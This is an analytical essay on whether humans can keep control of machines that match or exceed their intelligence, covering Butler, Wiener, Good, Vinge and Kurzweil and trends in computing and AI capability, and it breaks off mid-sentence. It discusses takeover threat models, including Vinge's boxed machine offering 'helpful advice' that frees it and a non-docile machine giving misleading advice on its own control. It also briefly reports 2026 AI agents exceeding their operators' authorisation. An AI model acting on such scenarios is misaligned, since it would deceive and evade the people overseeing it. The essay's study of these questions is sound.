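# Can humans stay in control of technology that matches or exceeds their intelligence?

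## The question and where it came from

The question of whether people can stay in control of machines that match or exceed their intelligence is older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler raised it in a newspaper letter in 1863. Several of the mathematicians and engineers who worked on the first electronic computers returned to it in the 1950s and 1960s, some of them with Butler in mind. It is now a question in artificial intelligence (AI) research, the philosophy of technology and public policy. Writers who expect people to lose control usually begin their argument with how fast machines improve. Their opponents answer that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people have long directed animals, experts and institutions that could do things they could not.

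People who debate this question tend to confuse three outcomes: machines may outperform people, at one task or at all of them; a process may run just as well without human work; or people may lose control. Each can happen without the others. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it doesn't threaten human control. Engines made working horses unnecessary, but the horses had never been in charge. A driver whose brakes fail loses control of the car, even though the car has not become more intelligent.

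Control here means the practical ability to direct, correct or stop a system, not formal authority over it. A manager who is authorized to shut a system down but learns of a fault a day late has little control. Human dominance is broader, and requires people both to set the goals that machines serve and to be able to correct or stop the machines. People can therefore lose dominance while they can still stop the machines, if they no longer set the goals.

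### The argument and its critics

The pessimistic case draws on more than a century of writing, and in its full form it has four premises.

1. Technology improves at an accelerating pace.
2. Information processing moves over time to ever more capable substrates, a substrate being the physical carrier that stores and processes information, such as DNA, nervous tissue or silicon.
3. Machines will match and then exceed human intelligence.
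4. The less capable cannot durably control the more capable.
5. Therefore human dominance will end.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware was steadily improving. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the emergence of humans from other animals. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such tests faster still would create a similar gap, and would no more be our tools than we are the tools of rabbits.

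A critic can reject any of the four steps in the argument. The best-known version of the acceleration step is Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". A critic can reply that rapid growth in one period tells us little about the next, since many things grow along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. Vinge himself described how this might happen with computers. If engineers failed to automate chip design as it grew more complex, hardware progress would level off, leaving very powerful machines but no runaway progress. On substrates, a critic can accept that brains came after genes and chips after brains, but deny that each took over from what came before it.

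Some objections to machine intelligence have been more philosophical. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer can compute, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. Milder critics accept that machines will outperform humans at one task after another, but doubt that this will amount to general ability.

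The critic also rejects the remaining premise, that greater ability determines who is in control. People can keep a technology within rules even if it is dangerous and poorly understood. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) offers recombinant DNA as a precedent. After the biochemist Paul Berg joined genes from a possibly cancer-causing virus to those of a gut bacterium in 1972, some scientists wanted a ban. Berg called for a moratorium. In 1975 more than a hundred scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to continue the research under strict conditions, including airlocks and microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Forty years of experiments followed without the predicted disaster, although laboratories mislaid smallpox vials and mishandled live anthrax.

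It is a useful precedent for institutions but a poor one for controlling intelligence, because a bacterium does not look for ways to escape. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in the same article, argued that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart as that agent. Rules for such an agent therefore could not rest on detailed predictions of its behavior, as rules for a microbe can.

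The argument depends mostly on this claim about control. The word "capable" too easily covers both skill at mathematics and the things that keep somebody in command, such as owning the power supply or having the police on one's side. If these differ, a reader can accept acceleration, new substrates and superhuman machines and still reject the conclusion.

### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler had arrived in New Zealand in 1859, the year Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. The book impressed him greatly, and he wrote several letters about it to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" in which he asked readers to regard machines as a new kingdom of nature. The vegetable kingdom had grown slowly out of the mineral, the animal kingdom had followed, and now a mechanical kingdom had sprung up,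 ranging from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. He argued that machines develop through a counterpart to natural selection, in which people keep and copy the designs that are useful to them and drop the others.

He extended the analogy in detail, partly for fun. Machines had rudimentary organs, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad, flat foot that kept the heat from marking the table. They could also go extinct, as clocks would once watches, their descendants, had replaced them. He wrote that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. He predicted that in the course of ages we would find ourselves the inferior race, and man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

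Butler thought life under the machines might be quite comfortable. He reasoned that we treat our animals kindly on the whole because we live off them, and that machines would likewise need us to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones. But he wavered on how long they would need us. In one sentence he wrote that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a little further on he granted that they might develop reproductive organs after all, since people want them to and already use machinery to make machinery. If machines were kind to us only because they needed us, that kindness would end once they no longer did.

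Butler took selection, descent with modification, rudimentary organs and extinction from Darwin, but he assumed the rest of his argument. He assumed that the newest kingdom would rule the older ones, which natural selection does not imply. Animals came after plants and still cannot live without them. He also assumed that the progress of his own century would continue for ages, that self-regulation would develop into something like a mind, and that machines would count as one party with one interest, even though they compete with one another for human customers. The largest gap in his argument is who does the selecting. If human use decides which machines survive, then people are in the position of breeders, who generally end up with animals that suit them. Butler needed to identify a point at which selection reverses, but he came no nearer than remarking that more men every day were "bound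 down as slaves to tend them".

Butler's 1863 letter ends by calling for war to the death on every machine. If this is impossible, he argues, then the harm is already done, we have raised a race we cannot destroy, and our servitude has begun. Nobody at the time could have given up all machinery, any more than they could have given up farming, so his conclusion was guaranteed. Yet any engine driver could shut off the steam. Butler's test detects only that people have come to need machines, and people can need a machine while keeping full command of it.

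A stronger version is based on rivalry between owners. Each owner can stop his own machine, but stopping first would put him at a disadvantage, so the machines keep running. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993. He said that every advance in automation brings a military or commercial advantage, so a law against such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first.

Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that destroyed its more complicated machines some five hundred years before the narrator arrives, in a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The narrator translates the treatise that set it off, "The Book of the Machines". Its author fears no existing machine, but he is alarmed by "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different". He wants the advanced ones destroyed, even if they are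 harmless, while people can still do it. His argument that machines can reproduce is better than the letter's. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system, and he suggests that people may play the bee's role for machines. The novel also contains a reply from an Erewhonian who thinks of machines as limbs that people keep outside their bodies. On this view, a man with a spade has a longer forearm, and it makes no sense to ask whether his forearm will become his master.

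### From Turing to Good

The first people to discuss the question with real computers in mind had read Butler. Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies computer science, spoke on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed each guest's talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, and referred his listeners to Butler's novel *Erewhon* for how this would happen. He gave a reason for thinking that machines would surpass us, but relied on a novel for the step from there to their taking control.

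He did not always take that step. In the same talk he considered intellectuals who would oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, a worry about being unnecessary. In another remark from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he imagined that people might be outdone by the machines but keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that even so we should "feel greatly humbled".

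Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, described how people could lose control of a machine even if it was not more intelligent than they were. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the popular reassurance that a machine produces only what people put into it, so its owners can interfere with it at any time. He complained that people had ridiculed Butler on this basis.

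Wiener argued that even if people can, in principle, understand anything a machine does, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it, and so criticize it only after the damage is done. An off switch does not help by itself, because somebody has to know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot sense where his limbs are, and so falls over as surely as if he were paralysed.

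Wiener's example was a checkers (draughts) program from the computer company IBM. It gave numerical weights to features of the position, such as pieces gained or mobility, and chose the move with the best total. From time to time it reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games won. After ten to twenty hours it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener judged that such machines had already escaped the completely effective control of their makers, and that what they did next depended on the purpose people had given them. A bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A machine that learned strategy from war games with the wrong scoring could win on points with a strategy that lost the country.

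Wiener's second argument was about intelligence. He said that we want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He supposed that a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have run his master's affairs, but he named no such slave. His argument from speed is much stronger, and it implies that people could lose control of machines even if machines never surpass human intelligence.

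Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he conceded that a machine may seem to have intentions, but said these are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer set. Newspapers covered the dispute, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a page from 1960 with a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat to man's world.

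Samuel's argument is a good reply to Butler, whose machines have interests and form a race, but it mostly fails to answer Wiener. Wiener's bottle factory has no will, and it causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do. Wiener had located the danger in what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions", the consequences that follow from the instructions and that nobody worked out in time. Samuel did establish that anyone who argues that machines will seize power has to explain where their wish to seize it comes from.

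Samuel returned to the dispute two decades later, after Wiener's death. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and close to an obsession. He also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952 because he believed computers would always remain far less complex than the brain, a belief that later computers had disproved. Samuel's judgment of the danger came early, after three decades in which computers were fast but, by human standards, not at all clever.

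The idea that machines would speed up their own improvement came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which people would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

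Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a path to machines that could design better machines. He thought the hard part was to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building a machine with a baby's potential would mainly take money, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it for a better design. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, and guessed 1978 as the date. He considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, and answered that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. This is also a fair answer to Samuel. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it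 unlikely.

The most quoted version comes from I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

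People who quote Good tend to leave out that proviso. Gizmodo published a complaint about this, and organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before the proviso. Yet the proviso raises the question of control, and it is circular. A docile machine will give honest advice on how to keep it docile, but a machine that is not docile may also give advice, and its less intelligent owners would struggle to tell the difference. Good still wanted the machine built. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early, and he thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. His dates were wrong, but his reasoning does not depend on them. It does depend on each improvement making the next one no harder, and he gave no evidence for that.

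Vinge thought that Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not faced its implications. He doubted that people could confine such a machine and use only its answers. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. The example combines Wiener's point about speed with Good's about intelligence. It is persuasive up to a point, but it imagines a human prisoner, who already wants to escape, so it leaves Samuel's question about the machine's will unanswered.

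### Machines and people in autumn 2026

How machines now compare with people depends on the task. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the research organisation Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The model's results were less clear on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. It scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-handling features that OpenAI had designed, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

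AI agents still struggle to work independently for long stretches. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). AI thus outperforms people at some tasks but still needs them for others. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents also went beyond what their operators had authorised. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive vary widely. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032. The median expert in a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June said 2050, but that survey used a more demanding definition, and the date assumes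 that general AI arrives before 2100.

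## Computing machines from 1890 to 2026: does progress accelerate?

The first premise of the pessimistic argument is that technology improves at an accelerating pace. In the everyday sense, anything that grows exponentially accelerates, because it adds more each year than the year before, but its doubling time stays the same. The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil makes the stronger claim that for computers the doubling time itself shrinks.

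The difference between steady and accelerating growth is small at first and enormous later. Suppose computing power doubles every two years for thirty years. That is 15 doublings, or about 33,000 times the starting power. Now suppose it doubles every two years in the first decade, every year in the second, and every six months in the third. That is 35 doublings, or about 34 billion times the starting power. The two cases are identical for the first ten years, but the accelerating one is 32 times ahead after twenty years and about a million times ahead after thirty.

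In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and found that his points curved upward. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

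### Five kinds of machine

Kurzweil's series starts with the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 United States census. Next came relay machines, which computed with electrically operated switches, and then vacuum-tube computers such as the one CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. Computers with separate transistors followed, and finally those with integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, so it covers only the last of these five technologies.

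The series starts very low. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), describes Herman Hollerith's census tabulator, which could only count the people in each category. In a government test in 1889, it took five and a half hours to process 10,491 cards, about one every two seconds.

Kurzweil argues that each kind of machine follows an S-curve, which levels off near some physical limit. As the limit approaches, money moves into alternatives, and the next kind of machine is usually already in use in some niche. Kurzweil (2020) gives vacuum tubes as an example in *celebrating*, a set of essays for the anniversary of one of his books. Engineers shrank the tubes through the 1950s until they couldn't make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Together, these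 successive S-curves look like a single unbroken exponential.

The dates fit this quite well. In Nordhaus's data, vacuum-tube machines run from 1942 to 1961, transistor machines from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 onward, so each new kind overlaps with the one before. But four successful transitions are a short record, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready.

The sixth kind did not arrive as Kurzweil expected. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would take over. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) describes what engineers did instead. Until about 2004, they could pack more transistors into a chip without raising its power consumption. After that, heat limited clock speeds, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip. From around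 2010, machine learning moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video and games. GPUs began in a niche, as Kurzweil's pattern predicts, but they are still integrated circuits, so they extended the fifth kind of machine rather than replacing it.

### Kurzweil's mathematics

Kurzweil explains the shrinking doubling time with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help people design the next ones:

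V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW, whose solution is W = W₀e^(abt). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/(ab). The feedback between computers and knowledge is therefore not enough to produce the acceleration Kurzweil argues for.

He gets it by adding money. As computers become more useful, people spend more on them, and he assumes that this spending, N, also grows exponentially, so that N = N₀e^(nt). If knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power, then

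dW/dt = bNV = abNW

The growth rate of knowledge is now abN, which rises with spending. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/n)(e^(nt) − 1)], an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls a double exponential. Each time spending doubles, the doubling time of computing power halves.

The formula Kurzweil printed in 2001 does not quite have this property. It raises an exponential to a power proportional to time, which puts time squared in the exponent, so the growth rate rises only linearly. He gave the correct form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He also considered steeper laws there. If knowledge grew at a rate proportional to its square, each doubling would take half as long as the last. Doublings of four years, two years, one year and so on add up to eight years, at which point knowledge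 would be infinite. He rejected this possibility because matter and energy appear to be finite and the double exponential matched his data.

The curve he fitted to the twentieth-century machines has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and a little over fourteen months in 2000. If the curve is extended, the doubling time falls below eleven months by 2026. He used it to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. But from 2000 on he switched to counting a type of calculation used in neural networks. He estimated that these calculations were at least a hundred times cheaper, a difference equal to about six years of progress.

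### Two centuries of data

Nordhaus assembled prices and performance figures for 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil. His unit of computing power is roughly that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in eighty. Adding machines can't run modern test programs, so he linked a series of different tests together, from addition speed for the early devices to complex scientific programs for the later ones. As a check, a colleague had a personal computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct measure and 410 billion times by the linked index, which is very close given the number of links.

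Nordhaus found that the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between manual calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before then, the best calculators in common use were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in four of five rounds.

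Kurzweil's three-year doubling time for 1910 to 1950 therefore averages a long, nearly flat stretch and a sudden jump. Nordhaus warns that his figures for the years before 1945 are crude, but Kurzweil had no better data, and Kurzweil's upward curve depends heavily on these early machines.

The later decades don't follow the curve either. The table shows how many years computing power per dollar took to double, calculated from Kurzweil's fitted curve and from the measured rates. For the years after 2006, it uses GPUs, the chips that improved fastest.

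| Period | Kurzweil's curve (years) | Measured (years) | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
| 2006–2015 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 3.7 | Coyle and Hampton |

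The measured doubling time lengthened for four decades, dropped below a year, and then lengthened again. Ordinary processors (CPUs) did much worse than GPUs after 2015. CPU power per dollar took about six years to double on the best of four tests, and on one test the cost of computing rose. Coyle and Hampton caution that they priced chips whereas Nordhaus priced mostly whole computers, so the two series cannot be joined exactly. They date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their regressions also show CPUs slowing significantly after 2005 on three of the four tests.

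The table also fits poorly with Kurzweil's explanation. If new kinds of machine drove the acceleration, progress should have sped up when transistors and then integrated circuits took over, but it slowed down between 1955 and 1985. The fastest decade, 1985 to 1995, came midway through the microprocessor era. Nordhaus pointed out that all the progress in the three decades before 2006 came from a single underlying technology, the stored-program design of 1946 running on descendants of Intel's 1971 microprocessor.

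The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that adding more points only makes the trends clearer. When Nordhaus added more points, exponential growth since 1945 became clearer, but the doubling time no longer shrank steadily.

This makes a large difference to forecasts. Kurzweil argued that even if his estimate of the brain's capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude, his forecast date would move by only a few years. His 2005 appendix gives a second estimate, for a more detailed simulation, that is a thousand times higher. That is about ten doublings, which would take ten years if computers doubled in power every year, but 37 years at the pace GPUs improved between 2015 and 2022.

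### Four objections

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the Finnish technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that people had stretched a remark about the cheapest way to manufacture chips into a law of computer performance, economics and even social change, and that the popular versions of this law did not match the data. Accounts of what Moore predicted do differ. His original doubling time was one year, which he revised in the mid-1970s to two years according to Kurzweil, or eighteen months according to Nordhaus.

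According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in November 2000. The count therefore doubled about every two years. If it had doubled every eighteen months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi that growth with a longer doubling time is still exponential. He had also argued in 2001 that speed per dollar is a better measure than transistor counts because it includes improvements in design. Both points are fair and defend exponential growth against Tuomi's criticism, but neither supports the claim that the doubling time shrinks. Moore himself revised his estimate toward slower doubling.

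The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected to the broader version of Kurzweil's law, which covers the whole history of life and technology. Kurzweil points out that major changes, from the first cells to the wheel to the World Wide Web, have come closer together over time. Modis had compiled lists of such milestones himself. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took thirteen of them, used the spacing between milestones to measure the pace of change, and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline.

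An exponential and an S-curve are hard to tell apart from early data. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of a pure exponential's, and at 10 percent it is 90 percent. The bend becomes obvious only around the halfway point, where the growth rate has fallen by half. An exponential that fits past data therefore doesn't rule out a ceiling. But the same difficulty weakens Modis's argument, because he had to estimate a ceiling from data that had barely begun to bend. His estimate also had the odd implication that we are about halfway through the lifetime of the universe. Both men also relied on lists of milestones, and almost any such list will be crowded toward the present because people remember recent events in more detail.

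Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist, argued in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005) that innovation was already declining. He counted more than 7,000 important innovations from a history of science and technology, divided them by world population, and found a peak in 1873. American patents per head peaked around 1915. His result depends heavily on the division by population. If the world's population doubles and the number of inventions rises by half, inventions per head fall by a quarter, although more is being invented than before. The result also depends on what a historian counts as one innovation. A modern processor contains thousands of inventions but may get a single line in the book. Huebner's figures are evidence that inventions take more people than they used to, but they are weak evidence about how fast machines improve.

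*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) gives better evidence on how much research was needed to keep improving chips. It compares growth in chip density with research effort, measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Density grew at a roughly constant 35 percent a year from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but the number of researchers needed to achieve this rose by a factor of more than 18.

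This challenges the core of Kurzweil's model. In his equations, the growth rate of computing is proportional to N, which is all spending on computation. An 18-fold rise in N should therefore raise the growth rate 18-fold, but the rate stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because Bloom and colleagues counted only research on chips, though research is how the spending is supposed to produce knowledge.

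A small change to the model gives the result they found. Suppose that knowledge becomes harder to extend as it accumulates, so that dW/dt = bNW^φ, where φ is less than 1 (Kurzweil's model has φ = 1). If N grows exponentially at rate n, knowledge settles into ordinary exponential growth at the rate n/(1 − φ). The growing number of researchers then keeps the doubling time from lengthening, and if that number stops growing, progress slows. The main way to avoid depending on more human researchers is for computers to do the research themselves, as in Good's intelligence explosion. N would then grow with W, and growth would accelerate only if the machines' help outweighed the increasing difficulty of the work.

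### Measuring AI directly

Computing power per dollar measures intelligence only indirectly, as Kurzweil acknowledged when he wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Since 2023 it has also been a poor guide to progress in AI, which became much faster after improvements in hardware had slowed. Two measures track what AI systems can do.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, which does not mean that it can be trusted to work alone for an hour.

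METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time is 196 days when calculated over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. This pattern is consistent with a shrinking doubling time. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

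Later figures are less dramatic. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. The evidence supports a speed-up in 2023 or 2024, but it does not show that the doubling time has kept shrinking since.

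METR's current tests may be unable to show a further speed-up. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test with few long tasks cannot distinguish a model with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60.

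Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 percent faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on the index therefore sped up once and has been steady since.

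Scores on the index can rise steadily while another measure of progress grows exponentially, because the index has no natural unit. A model with 160 points is not necessarily twice as able as one with 80. If each doubling in task length adds the same number of points, Epoch's straight line and a four-month doubling time could describe the same progress.

Two trends that Coyle and Hampton noted in 2023 help explain how AI sped up while hardware slowed down: the computing needed to train AI models was rising at an accelerating pace, and algorithms had been getting more efficient for a decade. In Kurzweil's terms, much of the recent growth probably came from N, the resources people put in, and less from V, the computing power each dollar buys. Spending can grow much faster than the economy for some years, but not indefinitely, so part of the recent pace may be temporary.

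None of these series has a doubling time that shrinks smoothly over decades. Chip density grew steadily for forty years. Computing power per dollar grew quickly but unevenly, and its growth has slowed since 2015. Growth in both measures of AI capability sped up around 2024, and it has been steady since in the one measure that still gives usable readings.

### Pace and control

Kurzweil concluded from his curve in 2001 that progress "will literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. Yet in the same essay he also expected, based on the same curve, that superhuman machines would appear to unenhanced people as "transcendent servants" and that other people would merge with the technology.

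A faster pace makes control harder in the way Wiener identified in 1960, because it leaves people less time to correct a fault. Suppose that a safety review of an AI model takes six months. If task horizons double every two years, the newest model's horizon will be about 20 percent longer than the reviewed model's when the review ends. With a doubling time of four months it will be nearly three times as long, and with one of 89 days about four times. By then, the reviewed model may no longer be in use. A short doubling time causes this problem even if it stays constant, so the problem would remain even if the critics of Kurzweil's law were right.

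But the equations have no term for who decides what the computing is for, so V, W and N would have the same values whether that was a government, a company or the machines themselves. A technology can also improve rapidly without having much influence. Nordhaus estimated that computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1 percent of the American capital stock in 1945, at the start of one of the fastest decades of progress in his series, and 2.3 percent in 2000. Coyle and Hampton found that firms had plenty of computing power, but that a lack of the skills and organisation to use it well held productivity back.

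People can also prepare some corrections in advance. An electrical fuse cuts off a dangerous current faster than anyone could reach the switch, because an engineer has already decided how much current is too much. But when nobody has foreseen a fault, a person still has to work out what went wrong, and the time available for that depends on the pace of progress.

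## From genes to brains to digital records: do new carriers of information take over?

The second premise of the pessimistic argument is about what carries information. For most of the history of life, genes carried nearly everything that one generation passed to the next. Then brains let animals learn, language let people share what they had learned, writing preserved it outside anyone's head, and computers now store and process it. Butler described an early version of this series when he wrote about a mechanical kingdom.

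The series from genes to brains to digital records supports a forecast about control only if each new carrier also came to direct the older ones. The case is strongest for brains. Genes build them, but a person can decide to fast or become a monk, and genes change far too slowly to stop it. The case for writing is weaker because, although laws and scriptures guide what people do, people write, interpret and enforce them.

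### Major transitions in evolution

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced the complexity of living things to a few large reorganisations. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their eight transitions, which produced replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA with proteins, cells with nuclei (eukaryotes), sexual populations, multicellular life, colonies and human societies.

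After these transitions, units that used to reproduce alone "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit", in the original wording quoted in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. A liver cell, for example, descends from organisms that once lived by themselves, but it now divides only inside a body and leaves no descendants when the body dies. The transitions also change how information is stored and transmitted, as when DNA replaced RNA as the main store of genetic information, or when language let people pass on things that genes do not carry.

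The two features do not always occur together. Language changed how people transmit information, but people did not become parts of a larger organism that reproduces for them. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* explains that many biologists therefore now leave language off the list and count only the cases in which a new kind of individual appears. The substrate argument blurs this distinction because its examples of new carriers come from DNA and language, while its examples of lost independence come from cells and colonies.

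*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler forms of life also remain after a transition and coexist with the more complex ones. Bacteria lived for billions of years before animals existed, but no animal can live without cells. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry themselves saw no theoretical reason to expect evolving lineages to become more complex over time.

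### How much information is digital?

*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) argues that the merging of biology with digital technology is a new major transition, already under way. The paper cites how quickly digital storage spread, from less than 1 percent of the information people kept in technological form in the mid-1980s to more than 99 percent thirty years later. It also cites the accuracy of digital copying, which can be better than that of RNA or DNA copying by many orders of magnitude. RNA copying makes about one error in every ten thousand to a million units, and DNA copying about one in every hundred million to ten billion.

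They estimated that the world stored about 5 zettabytes of digital data in 2014, or 5 × 10²¹ bytes. For the biosphere they used an estimate of 5.3 × 10³⁷ base pairs in all the DNA of all the cells on Earth. Each base pair can take one of four values, so it holds two bits, and four base pairs make one byte. The DNA therefore holds 1.325 × 10³⁷ bytes, and the gap is

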